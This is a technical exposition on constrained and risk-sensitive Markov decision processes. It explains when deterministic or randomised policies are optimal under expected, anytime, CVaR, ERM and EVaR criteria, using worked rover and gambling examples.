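A limit on expected cost can make randomising optimal, but under some limits a deterministic stationary policy is still optimal. In other problems, a deterministic policy can do as well as a randomised one by basing its actions on noise in the environment or on the time. If the limit has to hold on every run instead of on average, randomising does not help, but the policy has to keep track of the cost accumulated so far.

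### Limits that suit a deterministic policy

A planner can first solve the problem without its constraints. If the resulting deterministic policy satisfies them, it is also optimal for the constrained problem, because constraints only rule policies out. The planner has to check the policy itself, because zero Lagrange multipliers don't guarantee that a deterministic policy is optimal. In the commuter example, both multipliers are zero, but the only optimal policy chooses randomly between running and taking a taxi.

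A deterministic policy can also be optimal when the limits are tight. In the three-speed example, suppose the fuel limit stays at 5 and the time limit varies.

| Time limit | Best policy | Expected money |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | No policy meets both limits | – |
| 4 | Medium | 7 |
| 4.5 | Slow or fast, with probability 0.5 each | 3 |
| 5 | Slow with probability 0.6, fast with 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 or more | Slow | 1 |

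Every time limit strictly between 4 and 7 requires a randomised policy. At exactly 4, medium is the only policy, randomised or not, that meets both limits, so it is optimal despite its cost. If a timetable sets the time limit, the limit will equal such a value only by chance.

A designer who is free to choose the limit can do better by first choosing a weight on the constrained cost. As in Beutler and Ross's construction, a deterministic policy that is optimal for some weight is also optimal, even among randomised policies, when the limit equals that policy's own constrained cost. The designer can try several weights and choose among the resulting policies by comparing their objective and constrained costs. There may be few policies to choose from, such as only slow and fast in the three-speed example when fuel is free.

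### Continuous states and atomless transitions

A grid map treats all positions within a cell as the same state, but a rover's real state includes continuous quantities, which a deterministic policy can use in place of a coin toss. Suppose the agent in the three-speed example reads a thermometer before it leaves. The reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the instrument's scale, and the temperature doesn't affect the costs. If the state includes the reading, the agent can go slow when it is below 0.6 and fast otherwise. This policy is deterministic and stationary, and it has the same expected costs as the coin toss.

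The costs may also depend on the reading $x$. Let $g_i(x)$ be the difference between slow and fast in cost $i$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of readings. To match a 60–40 coin, the agent needs a set $B$ of readings at which it goes slow, such that

$$\int_B g_i \, d\mu = 0.6 \int g_i \, d\mu \quad \text{for every cost } i.$$

The robot could cut the scale into thin strips and go slow on 60% of each strip, which comes close to matching the coin if the costs vary smoothly. Lyapunov's convexity theorem shows that some set $B$ of readings matches the coin exactly, for any finite number of costs at once, if $\mu$ is atomless, meaning that no single reading has positive probability. The vectors of integrals over all sets $B$ then form a convex set. The empty set gives zero and the whole scale gives the full integrals, so some set gives exactly 60% of each integral.

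Problems with many steps are harder, because changing the action in one region also changes where the agent goes next, and the same rule has to apply at every step. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves that deterministic stationary policies are still enough. Its theorem for discounted problems assumes finitely many costs, each bounded at every step, and a fixed starting distribution. It also assumes that neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives a single state positive probability. Under these assumptions, every policy, however much memory or randomness it uses, can be replaced by a deterministic stationary policy with exactly the same expected costs. The costs and transition probabilities do not have to be continuous.

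Earlier work by the same two authors proved this only for deterministic policies that may change over time. They now show that a continuous path connects the occupancy measures of any two deterministic stationary policies, and that every point on the path is the occupancy measure of such a policy. With a single cost, the achievable values therefore form an interval. They extend the argument to several costs by induction. An agent in an atomless MDP has zero probability of returning to exactly the same state, so fixing one action per state restricts it much less than it would on a grid.

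The theorem extends to undiscounted problems that end at a goal, and the goal itself may have positive probability. This holds if a single bound on the expected time to reach the goal applies to all starting states and all deterministic policies. A rover that can drive in circles forever does not meet this condition.

Even when deterministic policies can match every other policy, a best policy may not exist. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) gives conditions under which one does, including compact sets of actions, suitable continuity and a bound on how fast rewards can grow. In one of its examples, an agent consumes part of a resource each period, and the authorities require the stock to stay high enough in expected discounted terms. Because the random shocks that drive the stock have an atomless distribution,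 some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. For a similar model without shocks, the paper's result guarantees only an optimal policy that randomises between two deterministic rules.

A coarse grid loses this property. As Feinberg and Piunovskiy point out, a model with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so they can produce only finitely many combinations of expected costs. Randomised policies can achieve the combinations in between. If the agent's thermometer distinguishes only $n$ equally likely bands, the best deterministic policy has a cost of 7 with one band, 3 with two, 4.33 with three, 3 with four and 2.6 with five. Three bands are worse than two because no whole number of thirds is close enough to 60%.

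With ten or more bands, the agent can round the slow share down to a whole number of bands and lose less than $4/n$. With the 65,536 levels of a 16-bit sensor, the loss is below 0.0001. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives general bounds on how quickly the error of a finite model shrinks as the grid becomes finer, under conditions that limit how abruptly the model changes between nearby states. The optimum on a fine grid may still randomise, but with one budget it needs to do so in only one cell, which usually matters less as the cells shrink.

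Continuous coordinates alone are not enough for the theorem. If the rover always starts from the same point with the same charge, that starting state is an atom. If it always leaves a charging dock in the same position with a full battery, that state is also an atom. If the choice that needs randomizing occurs at such a state, a deterministic policy has no random variation in the state to use instead.

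The deterministic rule also depends on the noise having the distribution assumed in the model. If the season turns cold and most thermometer readings fall below 0.6, an agent that uses the thermometer breaks the time limit on average, while an agent that tosses a 60–40 coin meets both limits on average in any weather. The theorem guarantees that a suitable deterministic rule exists, but the regions where it chooses different actions could be very complicated.

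Researchers have nevertheless used the result to justify learning deterministic policies directly. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the duality gap is zero in its continuous setting even when policies must be deterministic. The corresponding gap was 4.4 in the three-speed example without a thermometer.

### Policies that settle down after a while

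If the agent faces the same decision repeatedly, it can also vary its choice over time instead of flipping a coin. Suppose it repeats the three-speed trip forever with a discount factor of 0.9, and the limits of 5 apply to discounted averages, which are the discounted sums multiplied by 0.1. Trip $t$, counting from zero, then has weight $0.1 \cdot 0.9^t$. The agent needs slow trips with a total weight of 0.6. The first eight trips have a total weight of about 0.57, and the first nine about 0.61.

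The agent can therefore go slow on the first eight trips, go slow on the ninth with probability 0.71, and go fast on every later trip. Its average costs are exactly 2.6, 4.2 and 5. The optimal stationary policy has the same averages but chooses its speed at random before every trip.

This is an example of the policies in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* that are Markov during an initial period and deterministic and stationary afterwards. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that, under their continuity conditions, every discounted problem with $K$ limits has an optimal policy of this kind if at least one policy meets the limits. Randomisation adds at most $K$ actions in total, and changes over time add at most $K$ more.

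Removing the remaining coin toss often makes little difference. With only a counter that goes up to eight, the agent can go fast on the ninth trip without tossing a coin. It still meets both limits and spends 2.72, compared with 2.6 for the optimum and 7 for the best deterministic stationary policy.

The robot can reach 2.6 without flipping a coin if it never settles on one speed. After the first eight slow trips, it goes slowly again whenever the trip's weight is no more than what remains of the 0.6. This works because each trip's weight is no more than the combined weight of all later trips, which is true for any discount factor of at least 0.5. For general discounted problems, *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes* uses dynamic programming to construct the best non-randomised policy.

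Time dependence is harder to avoid when costs have different discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99, two costs have equal weight at the start, but after 100 steps their weights are about 0.00003 and 0.37. The best trade-off between them therefore changes over time. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that some optimal policy still becomes deterministic and stationary after a finite number of steps. Before then, randomisation adds at most as many actions in total as there are constraints.

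Whether this structure suits a robot depends on what the discount represents. The agent above meets its fuel limit by saving fuel on the first eight trips and then burning 9 units on every trip from the tenth onward. This is reasonable if the discount represents a chance that the mission ends after each trip. If the fuel supply has to last for years, the designer should limit the long-run average fuel use instead, and the agent should rotate between slow and fast trips. Letting the policy depend on time doesn't help when the agent makes the decision only once, as in the original three-speed example.

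### Limits that must hold on every run

Most single-robot budgets are not averages. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". They study anytime constraints, which require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget $\beta$ at every step with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big( d_0 + d_1 + \cdots + d_t \le \beta \ \text{ for every } t \big) = 1.$$

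An almost-sure constraint on the total cost requires the robot to be within its budget only at the end of the run. A constraint that applies at every step is stricter when the robot can recharge, because recharging counts as a negative cost. A rover that uses 130 units and then recharges 50 has a net use of 80, which meets a limit of 100 on the total, but a 100-unit battery would have run out before the recharge.

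A rover with 100 units of charge drives to a site and can then drill for a sample. The drive uses 40 units if the ground is firm and 80 if it is soft, and the two are equally likely. Drilling uses 50. The goal is to maximise the probability of getting the sample, but the charge used on the drive cannot be inferred from the rover's position at the site.

| Policy at the site | Chance of drilling | Average energy needed | Chance of needing over 100 units |
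|---|---|---|---|
| Never drill | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Always drill | 1 | 110 | 0.5 |
| Drill with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Drill only if the drive used 40 | 0.5 | 85 | 0 |

An average budget of 100 units would allow the rover to drill with probability 0.8, and the battery would then run out in 40% of runs. A policy that depends only on the position and drills with probability $p$ exhausts the battery with probability $p/2$, so it is safe only if $p$ is zero. To ensure this, the average budget would have to fall to 60, and the rover would never get a sample. If the policy also depends on the charge used, the rover can drill safely in half of its runs.

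McMahan and Zhu use a similar two-step problem to show that policies that don't depend on the cost history can be arbitrarily bad. The rover needs to track only the total cost so far, though, because two drives that used 40 units in different ways leave it with the same options. In the augmented state, which includes this total, the rover's policy is a simple deterministic rule.

Randomising does not improve on that rule. If any action the rover might draw can lead to an unavoidable overrun, the policy has a positive probability of breaking the limit. Safe actions cannot compensate for this, whereas they could if the limit applied to an average. Every action the policy might draw must therefore be safe, and the rover does at least as well by always taking the best of them.

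McMahan and Zhu turn this into a general proof. They start with any randomised policy and, after each possible history, keep only the action with the highest expected future reward among those the policy might draw. The new policy can produce only histories that were already possible, so its highest accumulated cost is no greater. They then work backwards from the last step to show that its expected reward is at least as high, because the maximum of several values is never below their average.

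Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, reach the same conclusion for a policy that must meet a requirement on every run even when the exact transition probabilities are unknown. Mixing an unsafe action with a safe one can meet the requirement on average at the current step, but runs that draw the unsafe action violate it at the next step. The policy may therefore randomise only among safe actions. Expected reward is linear in their probabilities, so at least one safe action is optimal without randomising.

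An action can stay within the budget now and still leave the rover without enough charge to get home. Ganguly and Ghosh therefore work backwards from the end of the run and count an action as safe only if it leaves at least one safe action in every possible next state, given the remaining budget.

Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012) had earlier found the same kind of policy in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, where the guarantee applies to the total reward itself. They assign a utility of minus infinity to every total at or below the required minimum. Any chance of such a total then makes the expected utility minus infinity, so the planner can treat the guarantee as part of an ordinary objective. The optimal policy is deterministic and depends on the history only through the accumulated reward.

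If the problem has a deadline, the policy may also depend on the time. For problems that end at a goal, Ermon and colleagues prove that the policy is stationary in the augmented state if every step before the goal has a strictly negative reward and the guarantee is achievable. The best action in a given augmented state then doesn't depend on how many steps have been taken.

One test of the method used a road network in San Joaquin County, California, with 18,263 junctions and random travel times. For one pair of start and destination, the guarantee reduced the worst travel time without changing the average. For another, it made the average trip longer. The effect on the average depends on whether one of the available routes is both reliable and fast.

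Tracking accumulated cost also takes more memory, because the planner has to store an action for each combination of state and accumulated cost, and usually for each time step. If the rover measures charge in whole percentage points, a 400-cell map grows to at most 40,400 augmented states, which is manageable. With arbitrary real-valued costs, however, the number of possible totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a problem with one original state, two actions and 15 steps. Approximation schemes can reduce the computation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents one that covers expected, almost-sure and anytime limits.

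Small errors in the budget can also have large effects. The drilling rover needs 90 units after an easy drive, so with a usable charge of 90 it gets a sample in half of its runs, and with 89 it never does. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best value can jump like this in general. If the budget limited only average use, a missing unit would matter less, because the rover could drill slightly less often.

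Some tasks have no policy that meets the limit with certainty. If every route crosses a slope where each attempt to climb fails half the time, the rover might fail any number of times, so no finite battery is guaranteed to last. A designer might then accept a small chance of failure, but randomizing can help again once the limit only has to hold with a probability below 1. If the drilling rover may exhaust its battery in 10% of runs, its best policy always drills after an easy drive and drills with probability 0.2 after a hard one. Randomizing raises its chance of drilling from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the state already includes the charge it has used.

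## Risk measured on the total cost

A designer who cannot rule out failure can account for risk in the objective by minimising a risk measure, such as CVaR or ERM, of a run's total cost. Under CVaR, the best policy never needs to randomise, but it may need to keep track of the cost the rover has already incurred. Under ERM and EVaR, it needs neither randomisation nor memory, provided that the planner sums the costs without discounting until the rover reaches its goal.

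### Mixtures and the value of a coin toss

Suppose a rover can take one of two routes, with random costs $X$ and $Y$, and it takes the first with probability $p$. Its cost $Z$ then follows a mixture of the two distributions:

$$\mathbb{P}(Z \le z) = p\,\mathbb{P}(X \le z) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{P}(Y \le z).$$

A risk measure $\rho$ is mixture-quasiconcave if such a mixture is never less risky than its less risky part:

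$$\rho(Z) \ge \min\{\rho(X), \rho(Y)\}.$$

*"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) shows that when the decision maker knows the probabilities of the outcomes, no random choice beats the best deterministic one under such a measure, whatever the set of options. A random choice can do better when the probabilities are unknown.

CVaR passes the test because it is the minimum of $\zeta + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}[(Z-\zeta)_+]$ over thresholds $\zeta$. For a fixed $\zeta$, this quantity for the mixture $Z$ is the average of its values for $X$ and $Y$, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. Choosing $\zeta$ separately for each route gives a weighted average no larger than choosing one $\zeta$ for both. The mixture's CVaR is therefore at least the weighted average of the two routes' CVaRs, and so at least the smaller one.

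The mixture's $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$ is the weighted average of the two routes' values, so its ERM always lies between theirs. For EVaR, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms at a fixed $\theta$, and the mixture again has to use one $\theta$ for both routes, while each route alone could use its own. The mixture's EVaR is therefore at least the weighted average of the routes' EVaRs. Mixing also cannot bring VaR below the better route's, because if neither route keeps the cost within $z$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, no mixture of them does.

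Some reasonable-looking measures fail. One is the mean plus the upper semideviation, which adds to the average cost the average amount by which the cost exceeds it:

$$\rho(X) = \mathbb{E}[X] + \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mathbb{E}[X])_+\big].$$

Let route A cost 0 or 38 with equal probability, and let route B cost 19 with probability 0.9 or 69 with probability 0.1.

| Choice | Mean | Upper semideviation | Sum | CVaR at level 0.2 |
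|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 19 | 9.5 | 28.5 | 38 |
| Route B | 24 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 44 |
| Fair coin | 21.5 | 6.5 | 28.0 | 45.75 |

Choosing the route by coin flip gives a lower mean plus semideviation than either route alone, but the highest CVaR of the three, because its worst fifth of outcomes combines route B's 69s with route A's 38s.

The semideviation falls because the coin changes the average above which excess cost is measured. For route A, this reference point rises from 19 to 21.5, and half of A's runs lie above it, so their contribution drops by 1.25. For route B, it falls from 24 to 21.5, but only a tenth of B's runs lie above it, so their contribution rises by 0.25. A fair coin averages the two changes, which lowers the semideviation by 0.5.

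A constraint hidden in the formula also explains the failure. Minimising the formula is the same as minimising $m + \mathbb{E}[(X-m)_+]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[X] = m$, and a constraint on an expected cost can make randomising optimal. CVaR has a similar formula, but its threshold $\zeta$ can be chosen freely. Variance passes the test for the same reason as CVaR, because the mean minimises $\mathbb{E}[(X-t)^2]$ over $t$.

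A coherent risk measure can still fail the condition, as the mean plus semideviation does. Delage and colleagues prove that all spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, meet it. The mean plus variance and the mean plus standard deviation also meet it, but the mean plus absolute deviation and the mean plus semivariance do not.

The gain from randomising can be large. In one of their examples, a manager must pick one of five projects and measures risk by the mean and the semivariance. The best single project has a risk of 0.05. The best lottery has a risk of −0.054, and it chooses between the two least attractive projects with probabilities of 63% and 37%, although each has a risk of 0.15 on its own.

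Once the manager has drawn a project with a risk of 0.15 in such a lottery, there is a reason to ignore the draw, because the project with a risk of 0.05 looks better. Delage and colleagues suggest committing to the result in advance, for instance by leaving the implementation to a third party or agreeing to pay a penalty for deviating. They also accept that some decision makers will reject the risk measure altogether for this reason. A robot that replans along the way would have the same problem, since it would discard the result of its own random draw.

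### Many decisions, and constraints

The rover could make the random choices for every decision in a run before it leaves. A randomised policy is therefore equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random, and under a mixture-quasiconcave risk measure it cannot have lower risk than the best of those deterministic policies. *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, by Cheng and Jaimungal (2022), shows that the same condition makes deterministic actions sufficient when the risk measure is applied step by step.

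These deterministic policies may need memory, however. If the rover tosses a coin each time it visits a cell, the results can differ between the first and second visits, and a deterministic policy that reproduces that run has to count visits. Randomizing may therefore still help when the policy must be memoryless.

Suppose the rover makes the same trip twice before it recharges, and the aim is to use at most 15 units in total. A safe route always uses 10 units, and a shortcut uses 4 or 30 with equal probability.

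| Rule | Chance of using at most 15 units |
|---|---|
| Safe route both times | 0 |
| Shortcut both times | 1/4 |
| Toss a coin before each trip, safe with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut first, safe route second | 1/2 |

The probability of staying within a budget is linear in the distribution of the total cost, so it passes the mixture test. The best rule is deterministic, but its choice depends on which trip the rover is on. If the choice can't depend on the trip, the best option is to toss a coin, which recovers only a third of the difference between the best fixed choice and the best rule.

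The guarantee that randomisation is unnecessary also fails when the designer adds a constraint. In the three-speed example, the 60–40 lottery between slow and fast costs 1 or 5 in money, while medium, the only single speed within the limits, costs 7. Even the lottery's worst outcome costs less than medium, so the lottery has the lower risk under CVaR, ERM, EVaR or any other measure that never assigns a lower risk to a higher cost. The mixture argument fails here because it replaces the lottery with either slow or fast, and each of those violates a limit on its own. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) mentions a related case, in which policies that trade off the expected reward against its variance can require both memory and randomisation.

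### The exponential Bellman equation

Suppose the rover has already incurred a cost $C$ and will incur a further random cost $Y$. Minimising the ERM of the total is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta(C+Y)}\big] = e^{\theta C}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Y}\big].$$

The factor $e^{\theta C}$ is the same for every option the rover still has, so the best option does not depend on the cost accumulated so far, and the rover does not need to keep track of it.

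For an undiscounted problem that ends at a goal, let $W(s)$ be the lowest achievable value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Y}]$ when the rover is in state $s$. Splitting off the first step gives

$$W(s) = \min_{a \in A}\; e^{\theta c(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s'), \qquad W(\text{goal}) = 1,$$

and the optimal ERM from $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log W(s)$. The step's cost now multiplies the future instead of adding to it. The right-hand side is still linear in the action probabilities, so one action per state is enough to attain the minimum, and the equation is the same at every time step.

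The sandy slope from earlier shows how the solution depends on $\theta$. Let each attempt to climb use 10 units of energy and succeed half of the time, and let the detour always use 25. If the rover always climbs, the equation becomes

$$W = e^{10\theta}\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 W\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{e^{10\theta}}{2 - e^{10\theta}}.$$

The expected cost of climbing is 20, which is lower than the detour's. The ERM of climbing is 22.5 at $\theta = 0.02$, where climbing is still the better choice, but it rises to 30.9 at $\theta = 0.05$, where the rover should take the detour. The better choice changes at $\theta \approx 0.033$.

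Once $\theta$ reaches about 0.069, the ERM of always climbing is infinite, even though the rover gets past the slope with probability 1. Each further failure is half as likely as the one before, but it multiplies $e^{\theta Y}$ by at least 2, so the expectation diverges.

### How discounting changes the risk level

If $Y$ is the discounted cost from step $t$ onward, measured from that step, then its contribution to the total is $\gamma^t Y$, and

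$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(\gamma^t Y) = \gamma^t\, \mathrm{ERM}_{\theta\gamma^t}(Y).$$

At step $t$ the rover should therefore act as if its risk parameter were $\theta\gamma^t$. The Bellman equation has to keep track of this parameter:

$$W(s,\theta) = \min_{a \in A}\; e^{\theta c(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, W(s',\gamma\theta).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the parameter falls to about 8% of its initial value after 50 steps. A rover that starts out cautious therefore becomes almost risk-neutral later in the trip, even if it returns to the same cell. The parameter depends only on time, so the best policy is deterministic and Markov, but generally not stationary.

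Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the effect with an example that goes back to Jaquette (1976). Every second period, an agent chooses between two gambles. The bold gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.5 and the risk parameter $\theta$ is 1. The agent values a gamble with payoff $X$ as much as a sure payment of $-\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$.

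| Time step | Effective risk parameter | Value of the bold gamble | Value of the cautious gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1.88 | 1.36 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

The cautious gamble is better only while the parameter exceeds about 0.456. The optimal policy takes the cautious gamble once and the bold one from then on, for a total value of 1.64. Always taking the cautious gamble is worth 1.53, and always taking the bold one is worth 1.21. The better fixed choice therefore loses about 7% of the optimal value.

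In this example, the policy becomes stationary after one choice. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states, some optimal policy always becomes stationary after a finite number of steps, though Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that this can fail with infinitely many states. A robot could store such a policy as a short schedule followed by a fixed rule. However, the fixed rule is nearly risk-neutral, which may not be what the designer intended when choosing $\theta$.

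Designers often justify a discount factor as the chance that the mission continues after each step. Discounting and random stopping give the same expected cost, but Su and colleagues show that they differ under ERM. Their example has one state and one action, with a cost of 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is exactly 2, so its ERM is 2 at every $\theta$. If the process instead stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the expected total is also 2, but the total varies because some runs last much longer than others. The ERM is then about 3.7 at $\theta = 0.4$, and it is infinite once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.53.

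A discount factor hides the uncertainty about how long the mission will last, and a risk-averse planner should account for that uncertainty. If the mission can end at random, the model should include a transition to an end state. Including this transition also removes the need for a policy that changes over time.

### Stationary optima for total cost

Without discounting, the risk parameter stays at $\theta$ throughout the run. Su and colleagues prove that some deterministic stationary policy then minimises the ERM of the total cost over all policies, including randomised and history-dependent ones. They assume a transient MDP with finitely many states and actions. They also assume that every non-terminal state has a positive probability of being the starting state, which simplifies the treatment of infinite values.

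The ERM theorem also requires the optimal value to be finite, which transience alone does not ensure. If the slope had no detour, the MDP would still be transient, but every policy would have an infinite ERM for $\theta$ above 0.069, so the ERM could not be used to compare them.

The proof has to work without the shrinking effect of a discount factor. For a fixed policy $\pi$, collect the multipliers in the exponential Bellman equation in a matrix with entries

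$$B_\pi(s,s') = P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, e^{\theta c(s,\pi(s))}$$

for the non-terminal states. Its rows can add up to more than 1, so one round of substitution can increase the gap between two guesses for $W$. Su and colleagues show that if a stationary policy has a finite value in a transient MDP, the spectral radius of this matrix, which gives its long-run growth rate, is less than 1. On the slope the matrix is the single number $\tfrac12 e^{10\theta}$, and it reaches 1 exactly where the ERM becomes infinite.

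They then bound the optimal value for a run of $n$ steps from both sides.

1. Start the Bellman equation from $W = 0$ in every non-terminal state. After $n$ substitutions, the result counts only runs that have already ended, so it is a lower bound. It rises with $n$ and converges if the optimal values stay bounded.
2. Take the actions that attain the minimum in the limit. They define a deterministic stationary policy.
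3. Follow this policy for $n$ steps, starting from $W = 1$. Its value is an upper bound on the optimum, and because the spectral radius is below 1, it converges to the same limit.

The optimal value lies between the two bounds, so it has the same limit, and the stationary policy attains it. The argument holds even when a problem has both costs and rewards. Earlier results on exponential criteria required all rewards to have the same sign, which would exclude a rover with a cost for using energy and a reward for collecting samples.

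Baier and colleagues show that for non-negative rewards, deterministic stationary policies are optimal under ERM, even if an opponent controls some of the states. ERM remains meaningful in this setting even if the expected total reward is infinite, because the total reward $X$ is never negative and the expectation of $e^{-\theta X}$ therefore cannot exceed 1.

### From ERM to EVaR

EVaR inherits the result because it is a minimum over ERM problems. For each $\theta$, some deterministic stationary policy has the lowest ERM, and the term $\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}$ does not depend on the policy. Writing $\Pi_{\mathrm{SD}}$ for the finite set of deterministic stationary policies and $X_\pi$ for the total cost of policy $\pi$,

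$$\min_{\pi}\, \inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X_\pi) + \tfrac{1}{\theta}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big\}
= \min_{\pi \in \Pi_{\mathrm{SD}}}\, \inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X_\pi) + \tfrac{1}{\theta}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

The EVaR of a policy in a transient MDP is finite even if its ERM is infinite for some $\theta$, because the ERM is finite for small enough $\theta$ and the EVaR is an infimum over all $\theta$. On the slope, always climbing has an EVaR of about 63 at level 0.2, although its ERM is infinite for large $\theta$. Su and colleagues handle the two remaining technical difficulties, which are that a best $\theta$ might not exist and that the limits over time and over $\theta$ might not commute.

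Their algorithm solves a linear program for each value of $\theta$ in a finite list and keeps the policy with the best score. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, it spaces the values so that $\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}$ falls by $\delta$ from each value to the next. Because ERM never falls as $\theta$ rises, no value in between can improve the score by more than $\delta$.

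Su and colleagues tested the algorithm on a gambling problem. The gambler starts with 1 to 7 units, wins each bet with probability 0.68, and plays until they quit, go broke or reach 7. The reward is the final capital, or −1 for going broke. At an EVaR level of 0.2, the computed policy always quits at once. At 0.4, it bets 1 unit as long as the gambler has more than 1, so every run ends with either 1 or 7 units. At 0.7 and 0.9, the gambler risks going broke for a better chance of reaching 7.

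The policies are easy to read because each one lists a bet for each amount of capital. The experiment provides little evidence about large problems, and the exponentials can cause numerical difficulties. Su and colleagues leave open how sensitive the algorithms are to rounding errors in the input. They also lack a practical way to start policy iteration, which needs an initial policy with a finite value.

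In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) study how the best ERM policy changes with $\theta$ in runs of fixed length, where it is deterministic and Markov. They prove that only finitely many policies, which they call the optimality front, are optimal as $\theta$ varies. The best policy stays the same over intervals of $\theta$ separated by breakpoints. In an MDP with randomly generated costs and transitions, each breakpoint almost surely changes the action in just one state at one time step.

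Their method computes how far $\theta$ can move before the current policy might stop being optimal, so it doesn't need to re-solve the problem over a fine grid of $\theta$ values. A designer who finds $\theta$ hard to interpret could compute the whole front and compare its policies by their distributions of total cost.

### Long-run averages

A robot that works indefinitely has no final total, and a designer may prefer to minimise the average cost per step. The risk-sensitive version divides the ERM of the first $n$ costs by $n$ and lets $n$ grow. As in the total-cost problem, $\theta$ does not shrink over time. The corresponding Bellman equation is

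$$\xi + h(s) = \min_{a \in A}\Big\{ c(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\theta}\log \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, e^{\theta h(s')} \Big\},$$

where $\xi$ is the risk-adjusted cost per step and $h(s)$ measures how costly it is to start in $s$. The minimising actions form a deterministic stationary policy.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace this result to Howard and Matheson in 1972, who assumed finitely many states and actions. They also assumed that every stationary policy eventually leads from any state to any other and doesn't visit states in a fixed cycle. If the process eventually leaves some states for good, the optimal cost can depend on the starting state, which cannot happen with ordinary averages under otherwise similar conditions. A rare start with very high costs can dominate the exponential average, even though its effect on an ordinary long-run average vanishes. For general state spaces, most existence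 results also require $\theta$ to be small.

If the average cost of nearly every long run approaches the same number, the CVaR of that average equals the same number, so the risk measure has no effect. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that Xia and Glynn (2022) instead averaged the CVaRs of the individual step costs and optimised this average over stationary policies. This criterion penalises high costs at individual steps rather than a high total cost over a run.

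### Static CVaR and the accumulated cost

Under static CVaR, the rover must take into account the energy it has already used. Suppose driving to a site uses 10 units of energy on firm ground (probability 0.9) or 50 on soft ground (probability 0.1). For the way back, the rover can take a safe route, which always uses 20 units, or a shortcut, which uses 10 with probability 0.8 or 40 with probability 0.2, an average of 16. The designer wants to minimise the CVaR of total energy use at level 0.2.

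| Rule for the way back | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|
| Always take the safe route | 50 |
| Always take the shortcut | 58 |
| Safe route after firm ground, shortcut after soft ground | 48 |
| Shortcut after firm ground, safe route after soft ground | 60 |

The best rule depends on how much energy the rover used on the way out, even though its position and options are the same after soft ground as after firm ground. After soft ground, the run is certain to be among the worst fifth. CVaR is the average cost of those runs, so the rover should minimise its average cost by taking the shortcut. After firm ground, it should take the safe route, which keeps the total at 30, because a failed shortcut would raise the total to 50 and put the run in the worst fifth. Choosing at random without knowing the energy used does not help, since any chance of taking the shortcut raises the CVaR above 50.

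Under ERM, the energy used on the way out multiplies the scores of both routes by the same factor, so the better route doesn't depend on which kind of ground the robot crossed. The safe route is better at $\theta = 0.1$, and the shortcut is better at $\theta = 0.01$.

The planner can find the best CVaR rule by fixing the threshold $\zeta$ first. What remains is to minimise the expected excess of the total over $\zeta$, which is an ordinary expected-cost problem if the state includes the accumulated cost. Let $y$ be the cost so far minus $\zeta$. For an undiscounted problem that ends at a goal, the Bellman equation is

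$$U(s,y) = \min_{a \in A} \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, U\big(s',\, y + c(s,a)\big), \qquad U(\text{goal},y) = y_+.$$

For each threshold $\zeta$, the planner starts with $y = -\zeta$ and computes $\zeta + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}U(s_0,-\zeta)$. It then chooses the $\zeta$ that minimizes this value, which is 30 in the drive example. After firm ground, $y$ is −20, and the planner takes the safe route because it has no excess, while the shortcut has an expected excess of 4. After soft ground, $y$ is 20, and the planner takes the shortcut because its expected excess is 36, while the safe route has an excess of 40. The total is $30 + 0.1 \cdot 36 / 0.2 = 48$.

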